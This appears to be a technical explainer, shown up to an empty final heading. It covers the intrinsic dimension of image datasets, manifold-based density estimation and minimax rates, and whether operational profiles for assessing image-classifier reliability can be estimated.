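# The intrinsic dimension of image datasets and the feasibility of estimating their density

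## What is being estimated: image data, dimension and density

The intrinsic dimension of an image dataset is the number of independent directions in which its images vary. Published estimates put it far below the number of values needed to store one image. This gap is relevant to whether anyone can estimate, from a sample of images, how probable each kind of image is. Those probabilities matter to engineers who assess image classifiers (programs that label images, for example as "red light" or "green light"), because a classifier's failure rate depends on which images it receives in use.

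### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue intensity at each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives this figure for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The count is the image's pixel dimension, also called its ambient or extrinsic dimension.

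Treating the numbers as coordinates makes the photograph a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a dataset a cloud of such points. The distance between two points in this pixel space is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. This distance does not always match how different two images look to people. If a picture of a striped shirt is shifted sideways by the width of one stripe's edge, many pixel values change a good deal, though a viewer may notice nothing.

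### Intrinsic dimension

The simplest case is one object on a turntable. Columbia University released COIL-100, a library of such photographs, in 1996. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, its makers placed each of 100 objects on a motorised turntable against a black background and photographed it every five degrees, which gives 72 pictures per object. Each picture has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. Only the angle changes between pictures of the same object, so the angle determines all 49,152 values, up to camera noise.

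In pixel space, then, the 72 points lie along a curve. As the turntable goes round, the point moves along this curve, and after 360 degrees it is back where it started. The curve bends through a great many dimensions, but it is still a closed loop, and one number fixes a position on it. Its intrinsic dimension is 1. (A plain white ball would be a degenerate case: the picture would never change and the loop would shrink to a point.)

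Each additional way of varying the picture adds a dimension. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, extended a smaller Columbia set, COIL-20, to three dimensions by also varying the scale of each object and rotating the image itself. They also used dSprites, whose computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts vary in scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. This set has four dimensions, inside a pixel space of 64 × 64 = 4,096. Sometimes the count is a matter of informed opinion, as with the 698 images of a sculpted face discussed in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). Researchers widely accept a dimension of three for these images: two for camera position and one for lighting.

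Nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs. *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance* (Murase and Nayar, 1995) describes an object's appearance as depending on its shape, reflectance, pose and illumination. Shape and reflectance are constant for a single rigid object. In a collection of holiday pictures, all four vary across many objects, and it is unclear how many numbers are needed to describe that variation. Researchers have to infer the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. Pope and colleagues use this approach to estimate a dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

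### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth curved surface, of any dimension, inside a larger space. The turntable loop is a one-dimensional manifold, and the skin of a ball is a two-dimensional one. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension than the space they are stored in. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis "controversial" for natural images, though they lean towards it. They repeat two informal arguments for it, which they credit to Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors.

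*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) presents one argument as a thought experiment. If you choose every pixel value at random, and repeat this until a person accepts the result as a natural image, you will practically never succeed. Natural images must therefore fill a vanishingly small share of pixel space. The other argument is that a photograph is still a natural image after you slightly brighten it, raise its contrast or deform it. So each natural image has neighbours on all sides that it can gradually turn into, like a point on a smooth surface, rather than being isolated in pixel space.

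These arguments do not establish that the dimension is low. Consider all the images whose every pixel value lies in the darker half of its range. They fill a cube with the full 150,528 dimensions, yet a random image lands in that cube with a probability of only one in 2 to the power 150,528. A set can therefore be extremely rare and still have full dimension. The argument from small changes gives a lower bound on the dimension but no upper bound, since every independent change that leaves a picture natural adds a dimension. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also point out that programs can compress images without visible loss and synthesise them from relatively few variables, which bears more directly on the dimension, but an actual number has to come from measurement.

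A single manifold is probably too simple a description of image data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites 2023 work by Brown and colleagues in which images of different classes appeared to lie on separate manifolds with different estimated dimensions. If so, a dataset's intrinsic dimension is a summary of many local intrinsic dimensions, each being the dimension in the neighbourhood of one image.

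The apparent dimension of a dataset also depends on the scale at which it is examined. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, explains that any cloud of data looks like a single point, with no dimensions, from far enough away, that the shape of the manifold appears closer in, and that noise makes the apparent dimension rise again closer still. If a camera adds a little independent noise to every pixel, the turntable photographs have one dimension at an intermediate scale and 49,152 at the finest.

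A third qualification is that, for a finite dataset, the bare claim "these data lie on a low-dimensional manifold" excludes nothing, at least as far as distances along the manifold are concerned. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits on some smooth closed two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion of those distances, provided that the surface may have any number of handles and any shape. Limits on the manifold's volume and on how sharply it bends give the claim content. Mathematicians often express the limit on bending in terms of the reach, which Koulakis and Seibold explain as the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has just one nearest point on it. A manifold that bends tightly, or nearly touches itself, has a small reach.

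### Density and how to estimate it

A density is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability that an input falls there. For a single variable, such as height, it is a curve, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the variable falls between them. The density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1.

Kernel density estimation is the textbook way to get a density from a sample without first assuming a shape for it, such as a bell curve. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes the estimate from *n* sample points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in *d* dimensions as

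$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel *K* is a smooth bump, commonly a Gaussian. The formula places one bump on every sample point, adds them up and rescales the sum so that its integral is 1. The estimate is therefore high where the sample points are crowded. The bandwidth *h* sets the width of the bumps, and choosing it is a compromise. Wide bumps blur real features of the density, an error that grows as $h^2$ in Chen's analysis. Narrow bumps make the estimate depend heavily on where the sample points happened to fall, an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n h^d}$. When the bumps are extremely narrow, as *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) describes, the estimate breaks up into separate peaks centred on the data points, and it then does little more than record the images in the sample.

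The difficulty with dimension comes from the quantity $n h^d$, which is roughly the number of sample points close enough to *x* to inform the estimate there, if the data spread over a cube with sides of length 1. The same difficulty appears when counting cells. Dividing each side into ten gives 10 cells for a line, 100 for a square, 1,000 for an ordinary cube, and $10^d$ for a cube in *d* dimensions. Estimating the probability of each cell, without assuming any connection between cells, requires at least one sample per cell and realistically many more.

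| Dimensions | Cells with ten divisions a side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 26 | 1 followed by 26 zeros |
| 150,528 | 1 followed by 150,528 zeros |

Dividing each of ten dimensions into ten intervals gives 10 billion cells. With a million images, at least 9,999 in every 10,000 cells would be empty. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

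The count is a worst case, which real data might avoid in two ways. The first is smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives the density has. If the density changes gradually, samples in one cell are evidence about neighbouring cells, so fewer samples are needed. The second is low intrinsic dimension. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns readers never to ignore the possibility that data which look high-dimensional lie on a curve or a surface. The turntable loop passes through very few of the cells in its pixel space. Once the cells are small, halving their side about doubles the number that the loop passes through, whereas for a surface the number would increase about fourfold. The exponent in this growth is the intrinsic dimension, not the pixel dimension.

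### Densities on a manifold

Data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold have no density in pixel space, so the word "density" must mean something different for them. Suppose the turntable stops at a random angle and the camera has no noise. Every photograph then falls on the loop, so the loop has probability 1. A density would have to integrate to 1 over the loop, but the loop is a curve with zero volume in pixel space, and any function integrates to zero over such a set.

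They can still have a density relative to the manifold's own length, area or volume. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues write the probability of a region *A* as an integral over only that part of the manifold *M* which lies inside it:

$$P(A) = \int_{A \cap M} p(x)\, \mathrm{dvol}_M(x).$$

For the loop, this is a line integral, and the density depends on the units used. If all angles are equally likely, the density per degree is 1/360 everywhere, but the density per unit of length along the loop varies. It is 1/720 where one degree of rotation moves the image by two units of pixel distance, and 1/180 where one degree moves it by half a unit. Views that change quickly as the object turns therefore have a lower density per unit of length than views that hardly change, even though all angles are equally likely.

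Camera noise spreads the photographs off the loop and so restores a density in pixel space, but an awkward one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that when pixel-space densities approach a distribution on a manifold, their values must grow without limit close to the manifold while falling towards zero away from it. (Strictly, stored pixel values are whole numbers, and sums should replace the integrals. Most of the literature treats them as continuous.)

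The same difficulty affects any measure of how good an estimate is. Two measures recur in this literature. The total variation distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn *P* into *Q*:

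$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\gamma}\, \|X - Y\|.$$

Here *γ* ranges over the transport plans, which are the ways of pairing a random draw *X* from *P* with a random draw *Y* from *Q*. Adding a trace of noise to every pixel of the noiseless turntable photographs changes the probability of the loop from 1 to 0. The total variation distance between the original and noisy distributions is therefore 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is at most the average size of the noise, which may be tiny. Because an estimate can be very accurate in Wasserstein distance and still be as far as possible from the truth in total variation, a claim that a method "learns the distribution" of images means little unless it specifies the distance used.

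### The operational profile

Software engineers used the probabilities of inputs well before image classifiers became common. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined the operational profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test differed from the expected figure, and attributes the discrepancy to a difference in operational profile.

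Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, carry the notion over to classifiers. For them the operational profile is a density *Op(x)* over the possible inputs. The probability of misclassification per input, which they write as *λ*, is the chance that the next input drawn from this profile gets the wrong label:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal X} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx.$$

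The indicator *I(x)* is 1 if the classifier mislabels *x* and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the profile over exactly those images on which the classifier fails. (If the images lie on a manifold, the integral has to run over the manifold.)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of night-time images and 0.1% of daytime images. If one image in ten is taken at night, *λ* is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059. If half are, *λ* for the same classifier is 0.0255, more than four times as high.

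An assessor can evaluate the classifier without knowing the profile by counting its errors on enough labelled images drawn at random from actual use. But rarer errors require more labelled images, and Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often balance their data across categories, so that the classifier does well on each one, instead of matching the proportions of actual use. Unlabelled images from operation are cheaper. If an assessor could use them to estimate *Op(x)*, they could test the classifier closely around chosen images and weight each result by how often such images occur.

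Researchers disagree about whether it is feasible to estimate the density of image data. Some argue that image datasets have few enough intrinsic dimensions to make this feasible, while others argue that even a few dozen dimensions are too many. A third view is that generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling a sample, can learn image densities whether or not the dimension is low. A fourth is that an assessor can work in a compressed representation of the images instead of pixel space. These views differ on what the intrinsic dimension is, whether trained generative models get the density right, and how accurate an estimate must be to support a reliability claim.

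## The view that image datasets have few dimensions

The case for estimating image densities rests on two claims. The first is that the number of samples needed depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, and hardly at all on the pixel dimension. The second is that the intrinsic dimension of ordinary image datasets is a few dozen at most. If both claims are right, an assessor with a large sample of photographs has a far easier problem than one would expect from the 150,528 numbers in each photograph. The second claim can be tested by measurement, and the first measurements used tiny fragments of images.

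### Patches of nine pixels

Small patches are easier to study than whole photographs because a sample can cover the space they lie in. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, cut patches of 3 × 3 pixels at random from 4,167 photographs and kept the 20% with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million in all. They subtracted each patch's average brightness (on a logarithmic scale) and rescaled the patch to a standard contrast. Each adjustment removes one of the nine dimensions, so the patches lie on the seven-dimensional surface of a sphere.

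Half of the patches fall within less than 6% of this sphere's volume, whereas they would spread evenly over it if all patterns were equally common. The most common patches look like blurred edges between a lighter and a darker area. Two numbers describe such an edge, its angle and its distance from the centre of the patch, so the possible edges form a two-dimensional surface on the sphere. Lee and colleagues computed this surface and measured how far the real patches lie from it. About half lie within 26 degrees, a region with 9% of the sphere's volume. Near the surface, the density of patches rises roughly as $\theta^{-2.5}$, where *θ* is the angular distance to the surface. The density therefore grows without limit as *θ* approaches zero, as one would expect of data close to a lower-dimensional manifold.

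Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues, in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (2007), found that the densest two-dimensional part has the overall shape of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. *Move Schedules* (2021), a paper on computational topology, reports that about 60% of the high-contrast patches lie close to a model of this surface, in a region that takes up about 21% of the sphere's volume. Researchers have since analysed patches of optical flow, which records how each point of a picture moves from one frame to the next. According to *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026), they propose a torus, also a two-dimensional surface, as a model for these patches.

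These results are about where most high-contrast patches lie. Having 60% of the patches in 21% of the volume is a threefold concentration, which is much weaker than confinement to a surface, and the researchers had already set aside the 80% of patches with less contrast. Each patch also has only nine pixels, while a picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains more than 5,000 non-overlapping 3 × 3 patches. If each patch varied independently in two dimensions, the picture would vary in more than 10,000 dimensions.

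Lee and colleagues expected their findings to extend to larger patches, because an edge has only two parameters (angle and position) and a bar has three (angle, position and width), regardless of the number of pixels. This is a good argument for patches that contain a single edge, but a photograph contains many, and its dimension depends on how tightly they constrain one another. Researchers therefore have to measure the dimension of whole images.

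### Reading the dimension from neighbour distances

Most measurements on whole images use an estimator from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004), which infers dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of sample points within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and on a *d*-dimensional manifold it grows by a factor of $2^d$.

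To turn this into a formula, take one image *x* and suppose that the density is roughly constant close to it. The expected number of sample points within distance *r* is then $c\,r^d$. The constant *c* combines the sample size, the local density and the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Levina and Bickel model the neighbours as a Poisson process, the standard model for points that fall independently at random. As the radius grows, new neighbours appear at a rate equal to the derivative of the expected count, $c\,d\,r^{d-1}$. If *N* neighbours appear within radius *R*, at distances $T_1, \dots, T_N$, the log-likelihood of that observation is

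$$\ell(c,d) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\!\left(c\,d\,T_j^{\,d-1}\right) - c\,R^d.$$

The most likely values of *c* and *d* are those at which both partial derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to *c* gives $c R^d = N$, so the expected count equals the observed one. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to *d* gives

$$\frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\frac{R}{T_j}.$$

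The constant *c* has dropped out, and the local density with it, so a researcher can estimate the dimension without first knowing the density. This is useful because the density is what the assessor ultimately wants to estimate.

In practice it is convenient to fix the number of neighbours, *k*, and let *R* be the distance to the *k*-th nearest. That leaves *k* − 1 closer neighbours, and the estimate at *x* becomes

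$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \log\big(T_k(x)/T_j(x)\big)},$$

where $T_j(x)$ is the distance from *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the three nearest neighbours of an image lie at distances 9, 9.5 and 10. The natural logarithms of 10/9 and 10/9.5 are 0.105 and 0.051. Their average is 0.078, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that, about 12.8. If the distances had been 2, 5 and 10, the estimate would have been about 0.9. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball, and so most of the points in it, lie close to its surface.

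An estimate from a single image is very unstable. Moving the nearest neighbour in the example from 9 to 8 lowers the result from 12.8 to 7.3. Levina and Bickel therefore took the mean of the local estimates over the whole dataset. In 2005 David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that this is the wrong average. As *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains, if one treats the neighbourhoods as independent, the likelihood for the whole dataset is highest at the harmonic mean of the local estimates. In other words, one should average the inverses and invert the result:

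$$\hat d_k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\hat d_k(x_i)}.$$

For two images with local estimates of 10 and 30, the ordinary mean is 20 and the corrected figure is 15. The correction matters most when *k* is small. A calculation by Levina and Bickel implies that, even when every assumption holds, a local estimate is on average (*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2) times the true dimension, or twice the true dimension at *k* = 3. The average of the logarithms equals 1/*d* on average at any *k*, so averaging before inverting avoids the error.

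A larger *k* gives a steadier estimate, but it needs a wider ball, which makes the assumption of constant density less plausible. The assumption causes larger errors as the dimension rises, because very few sample points then lie close to any given one. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, the estimates were too low for high dimensions. They called this a problem "shared by all dimension estimators", and added that it would seldom matter because the dimension is not very high in most interesting applications. But whether photographs have a high dimension is in dispute.

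In their two tests on images, by contrast, the estimates were too high. For the 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which have an accepted dimension of three, the estimate was 4.3. For 481 video frames of a rotating hand, it was 3.1, although the hand moved along a one-dimensional path. Levina and Bickel considered both figures reasonable because, they argued, several basic views, such as front and profile, are needed to represent all the poses. But the number of basic views differs from the intrinsic dimension. The hand's images, like those of the object on the turntable, have one dimension however many views they include.

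### The measurements of 2021

Pope and colleagues applied the corrected estimator to seven widely used datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed in the street. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and MS-COCO contains everyday scenes. For very large datasets such as ImageNet, they kept the computation manageable by computing the estimate only at a random sample of images, but they searched the whole dataset for those images' neighbours.

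| Dataset | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Even the highest figure, 43 for ImageNet, is about 3,500 times smaller than the pixel dimension. The order of the datasets is also plausible, with digits at the bottom and varied photographs at the top, and it barely depends on *k*. (CelebA is the exception: it starts below CIFAR-100 and ends above it.)

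The figures do depend on *k*, mostly through a factor of (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1). Dividing by this factor turns the ImageNet row into 52, 51, 48 and 45, and the CIFAR-10 row into 26, 28, 28 and 27. The MNIST row settles at about 14. Only CelebA still rises steeply, from 18 to 27. The factor would appear if the calculation had corrected the same bias twice, once by dividing the sum of logarithms by *k* − 2, as Levina and Bickel suggest for local estimates, and again by averaging the inverses. The formula printed in the paper divides by *k* − 1, so this is only an inference from the numbers. If it is correct, the figures for *k* = 3 are about half what they should be, and the corrected estimate for ImageNet is around 50. That is still far below 150,528, but with ten divisions a side, going from 26 dimensions to 50 multiplies the number of cells by 10<sup>24</sup>.

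Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial images whose dimension they could limit. They used a version of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on ImageNet, that turns 128 random numbers, its latent inputs, into a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. They set all but ten of the inputs to zero and varied those ten at random. The resulting set of images cannot have more than ten dimensions, because the network consists of linear maps, shifts and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and none of these can add a dimension.

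For images of basenji dogs, the estimates approached 10 as the number of images grew, though they varied with *k*. For several other categories, the estimates were below 10 for every choice of *k*. Pope and colleagues suggest that the coffee images may really have fewer than ten dimensions. The test is weak because 10 is only an upper bound on the true dimension, so an estimate below 10 could be either accurate or wrong.

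Still, the test is good evidence that the estimator can give a sensible answer for complicated images of low dimension. It counters the objection that distances between pictures in pixel space are too erratic to reveal anything. The test is much weaker evidence for an estimate of 43, because close neighbours are far scarcer at 43 dimensions than at 10. Researchers have since disputed the 2021 figures. The paper's own appendix already contained grounds for doubt, since the estimates there level off as more inputs vary and other estimators give quite different numbers for the same datasets.

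### Dimension and the amount of training data

Neural networks learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per category. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that image data have a very low dimension, since learning in a high-dimensional space should require far more examples. This evidence is indirect, because a network's inductive bias (its built-in preference for some solutions over others) might also explain why so few examples are enough. They therefore varied the dimension of the data to test whether the number of examples needed changed too.

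In the first experiment, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN to produce 32 × 32-pixel pictures of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to tell the breeds apart on increasingly large sets of these pictures, and measured its errors on 1,700 others. The network needed more training images to reach a given error rate when more inputs were free.

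The second experiment kept 128 free inputs and varied the size of the pictures from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels. The number of values per picture rose from 768 to 196,608, but this made little or no difference to the amount of data needed. The result fits the view well, but the test was lenient because Pope and colleagues resized the pictures by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which enlarges an image by repeating its pixels and so adds nothing new to learn. A better camera also increases the number of pixels, but it may record fine detail that varies from picture to picture.

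Results on real images were less clear-cut. Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of categories from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and resized all the images to 32 × 32 pixels. At one setting of *k*, the estimated dimensions were 9.8 for MNIST, 11.6 for SVHN, 15.9 for CIFAR-10 and 19.8 for ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimates generally needed more training data. But with few training images, a dataset with a higher estimate was sometimes easier to learn than one with a lower estimate, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 differed less than their estimates would suggest. Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension matters on real data but is not the only factor. The best published accuracies at the time support that conclusion. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy on it was 93.5%, compared with 99.4% on CIFAR-10, presumably because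 a classifier must distinguish a hundred categories instead of ten.

Pope and colleagues also tested FONTS, a dataset of printed characters that can be scaled, shifted, rotated and sheared. With *k* = 5, the estimate was 3.2 with no transformations and rose to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as they added the four transformations one at a time. The amount of training data needed again rose in roughly the same order. The estimator detects each new source of variation but does not count them equally, since the first transformation added 2.7 to the estimate and the last only 0.6. The estimates are better for ranking datasets than for giving the dimension of any one of them.

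These experiments also involve classification, which is a different task from density estimation. To tell basenjis from beagles, a network only has to find a boundary between two groups of pictures, without learning how common each kind of basenji picture is. An assessor who wants the operational profile has to estimate how common each kind is, which could be very hard even on data that a classifier learns easily. The experiments show that intrinsic dimension affects the difficulty of classification. They make it plausible that it also affects the difficulty of density estimation, but they do not test this.

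### Medical images, faces and deployment data

The most thorough follow-up is *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Konz, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same estimator, with *k* = 20, to 7,500 images from each of seven sets of X-ray, MRI and CT images. The estimate was 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, and 20 for chest X-rays. Radiological datasets tended to have lower estimates than datasets of natural images. Resizing the images or using fewer of them barely changed the estimates.

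Low estimates for these images make sense because chest X-rays all show nearly the same arrangement of organs from nearly the same position, while ImageNet has photographs of almost anything from any angle. This is encouraging for the low-dimensional view because many deployed classifiers also work in a narrow setting. The estimate for pairs of ImageNet categories is also lower, at about 20 compared with 26 to 43 for the full dataset, although the smaller pictures and samples may explain part of the difference.

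Konz and colleagues also found that datasets with a low dimension can still be hard to classify. All three X-ray sets were harder to classify than pairs of ImageNet categories, despite having less than half of ImageNet's estimated dimension. Within each group of datasets, though, accuracy fell as dimension rose. With 2,000 training images, it fell by about 1.9 percentage points with each additional dimension across the radiological datasets, and by about 0.75 points across the natural ones.

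Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compare eleven datasets and six networks and offer an explanation for the difference in difficulty between medical and natural images. They define a dataset's label sharpness as the largest ratio, over pairs of images, of the difference in label to the distance in pixel space. It is high when two nearly identical images can have different labels. For example, a small tumour changes the correct label of a breast scan but few of its pixels. Typical values were about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones. They caution that other factors may contribute to the difference in difficulty.

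This matters for an assessor as well as a classifier. If the images that cause failures differ only slightly from those that do not, a density estimate has to be accurate at a very fine scale to separate them. Having few dimensions reduces the number of cells needed at any given scale, but it does not determine how fine the scale must be.

Estimates for faces depend heavily on how much the pictures vary. The estimate was 4.3 for the sculpted face under controlled lighting and between 9 and 26 for the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The higher figure is unsurprising because CelebA contains many people in many settings. But its estimate also changes the most with *k*, so neither end of that range is very reliable.

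For driving, *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets* (2020) uses Levina and Bickel's estimator and four collections of street scenes (Cityscapes, BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and IDD). Researchers assembled these collections for training and testing, so they may not match what one car's camera records over a year. The medical figures have the same limitation. Konz and colleagues chose their samples so that exactly half the images were positive for the condition, which is not the proportion found in a hospital.

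None of the measurements described here used the unfiltered images that a deployed system receives, and it is hard to predict how the dimension of those images would compare. Images from a camera fixed above a factory line vary far less than those in ImageNet. A camera on a car records rain, glare, dirt on the lens and long stretches of nearly identical road, so its images may have a low local dimension in some conditions and a high one in others.

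The type of sensor can matter too. Lee and colleagues repeated their patch study with a laser scanner, which records distances instead of brightness. About 80% of the high-contrast patches fell within 0.14% of the sphere's volume, close to one of 510 patterns with only two distance values. They formed separate clusters, whereas the camera patches had formed a continuous surface. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fact that a camera averages the light reaching each pixel, while the scanner usually records the distance to the nearest object within it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a dimension measured on photographs applies to a system with a different sensor.

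## The view that a few dozen dimensions are still too many

One can accept both claims of the low-dimensional view and still doubt that anyone can estimate the density of images. Even if the required sample size depends on the intrinsic dimension instead of the pixel dimension, it grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, and 26 or 43 dimensions may already be too many. Statisticians express this difficulty as a minimax rate, the fastest speed at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over a class of distributions as the sample grows. The rates for data on a manifold are faster than those for pixel space, but they are also the main evidence for the pessimistic view.

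### What low dimension achieves

For a density with no special structure in pixel space, the error in estimating it at a single point shrinks at best in proportion to $n^{-b/(2b+D)}$, where *n* is the number of samples, *D* is the number of pixel values per image and *b* is the smoothness of the density. At this rate, with the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph and a smoothness of 2, the error from a million images is only about 0.02% smaller than the error from one.

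The exponent is far better when the data lie on a manifold. Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2020) proved in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* that the intrinsic dimension *d* then replaces *D*, so the error shrinks like $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$. Their estimator is ordinary kernel density estimation, with distances measured in pixel space, except that it divides by the bandwidth raised to the power *d* rather than *D*. This works because a smooth manifold is nearly flat very close to any image, so the sample points within a small radius fill a *d*-dimensional disc. Because the kernel is symmetrical, its integral over the disc is the same whichever way the disc tilts. The analyst therefore needs to know only the manifold's dimension, which can be estimated from the same data. No method has a better exponent, and this estimator attains it if the manifold is smooth enough.

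The theorem covers density estimation on compact manifolds without edges, and only at points already known to be on the manifold, such as images in the sample. It also requires a lower limit on the reach, so that the manifold cannot bend too sharply or pass too close to itself. Berenfeld and Hoffmann show that without this limit, the worst-case error of any method stays above half the gap between the highest and lowest densities allowed, however large the sample.

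Finding the manifold is a separate problem. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2012), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the largest gap between the estimated manifold and the true one. They show that this error shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. To prove that no method can do better, they compare a flat sheet with the same sheet after a ball has pushed a small bump into it.

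Let the bump have height *γ*. The limit on the reach prevents the bump from being steep, so it is about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ wide in each of the *d* directions and covers about $\gamma^{d/2}$ of the sheet. The data lie in a thin band of noise around the sheet, and the bump shifts this band by *γ*, so the two distributions differ by about $\gamma^{d/2+1}$ in total. If *n* is much smaller than $1/\gamma^{d/2+1}$, the sample will probably contain no sign of the bump. Setting the two equal and solving for *γ* gives the rate.

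Genovese and colleagues assume that the noise is perpendicular to the manifold, and they call this assumption critical. They also say that the estimator in their proof is not practical, so a good minimax rate may not be achievable in practice. They offer a simple alternative, but its error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/D}$ (again up to a logarithm), where the exponent once more depends on the pixel dimension $D$.

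The two problems come together in the work of Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*. They cut the manifold into overlapping patches, because a closed surface such as a sphere has no single smooth coordinate system. On each patch, their method learns a map from images to *d* coordinates and a map back, and estimates how probability spreads over those coordinates. For the Wasserstein distance and noise-free data, the minimax error is the largest of three terms, up to logarithmic factors:

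$$n^{-1/2}, \qquad n^{-(b+1)/(2b+d)}, \qquad n^{-s/d}.$$

The second term is the error from estimating the density if the manifold were known, and the third is the error from locating the manifold, whose smoothness is *s*. The pixel dimension does not appear in any of the three exponents.

Two recent papers give similar rates for diffusion models. By learning to remove noise from images, these models learn the scores of the noisy images (the gradients of their log density). *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the second of the three terms above as the error in Wasserstein distance, again up to logarithms. The proof splits the score into two parts. One pulls a noisy image straight towards the manifold and has a simple form. The other adjusts the image's position along the manifold, and a network can represent it using about *d* variables.

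Like Tang and Yang, Zhang and colleagues require a density that never falls below some positive limit on the manifold. This assumption is awkward for an assessor because it rules out kinds of image that are possible but extremely rare. Yakovlev, Markovich and Puchkin (2025), in *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching*, need neither this assumption nor any condition on the reach. In their model, a smooth map turns *d* uniform random numbers into an image, and Gaussian noise is then added to every pixel. The squared error of the estimated score shrinks like $n^{-2b/(2b+d)}$, where *b* is now the smoothness of the map.

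They also mention a flaw in a 2023 proof by Oko and colleagues, on which two 2024 results about diffusion models on manifolds relied. The flaw can be repaired without changing the rates in *n*. A more lasting problem is that the 2025 and 2026 theorems are both about the best-fitting network in a prescribed class, which training may not find. Yakovlev and colleagues also limit the high-order derivatives of the networks in their class, and they acknowledge that these limits are hard to enforce in practice.

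### Why the sample still has to be enormous

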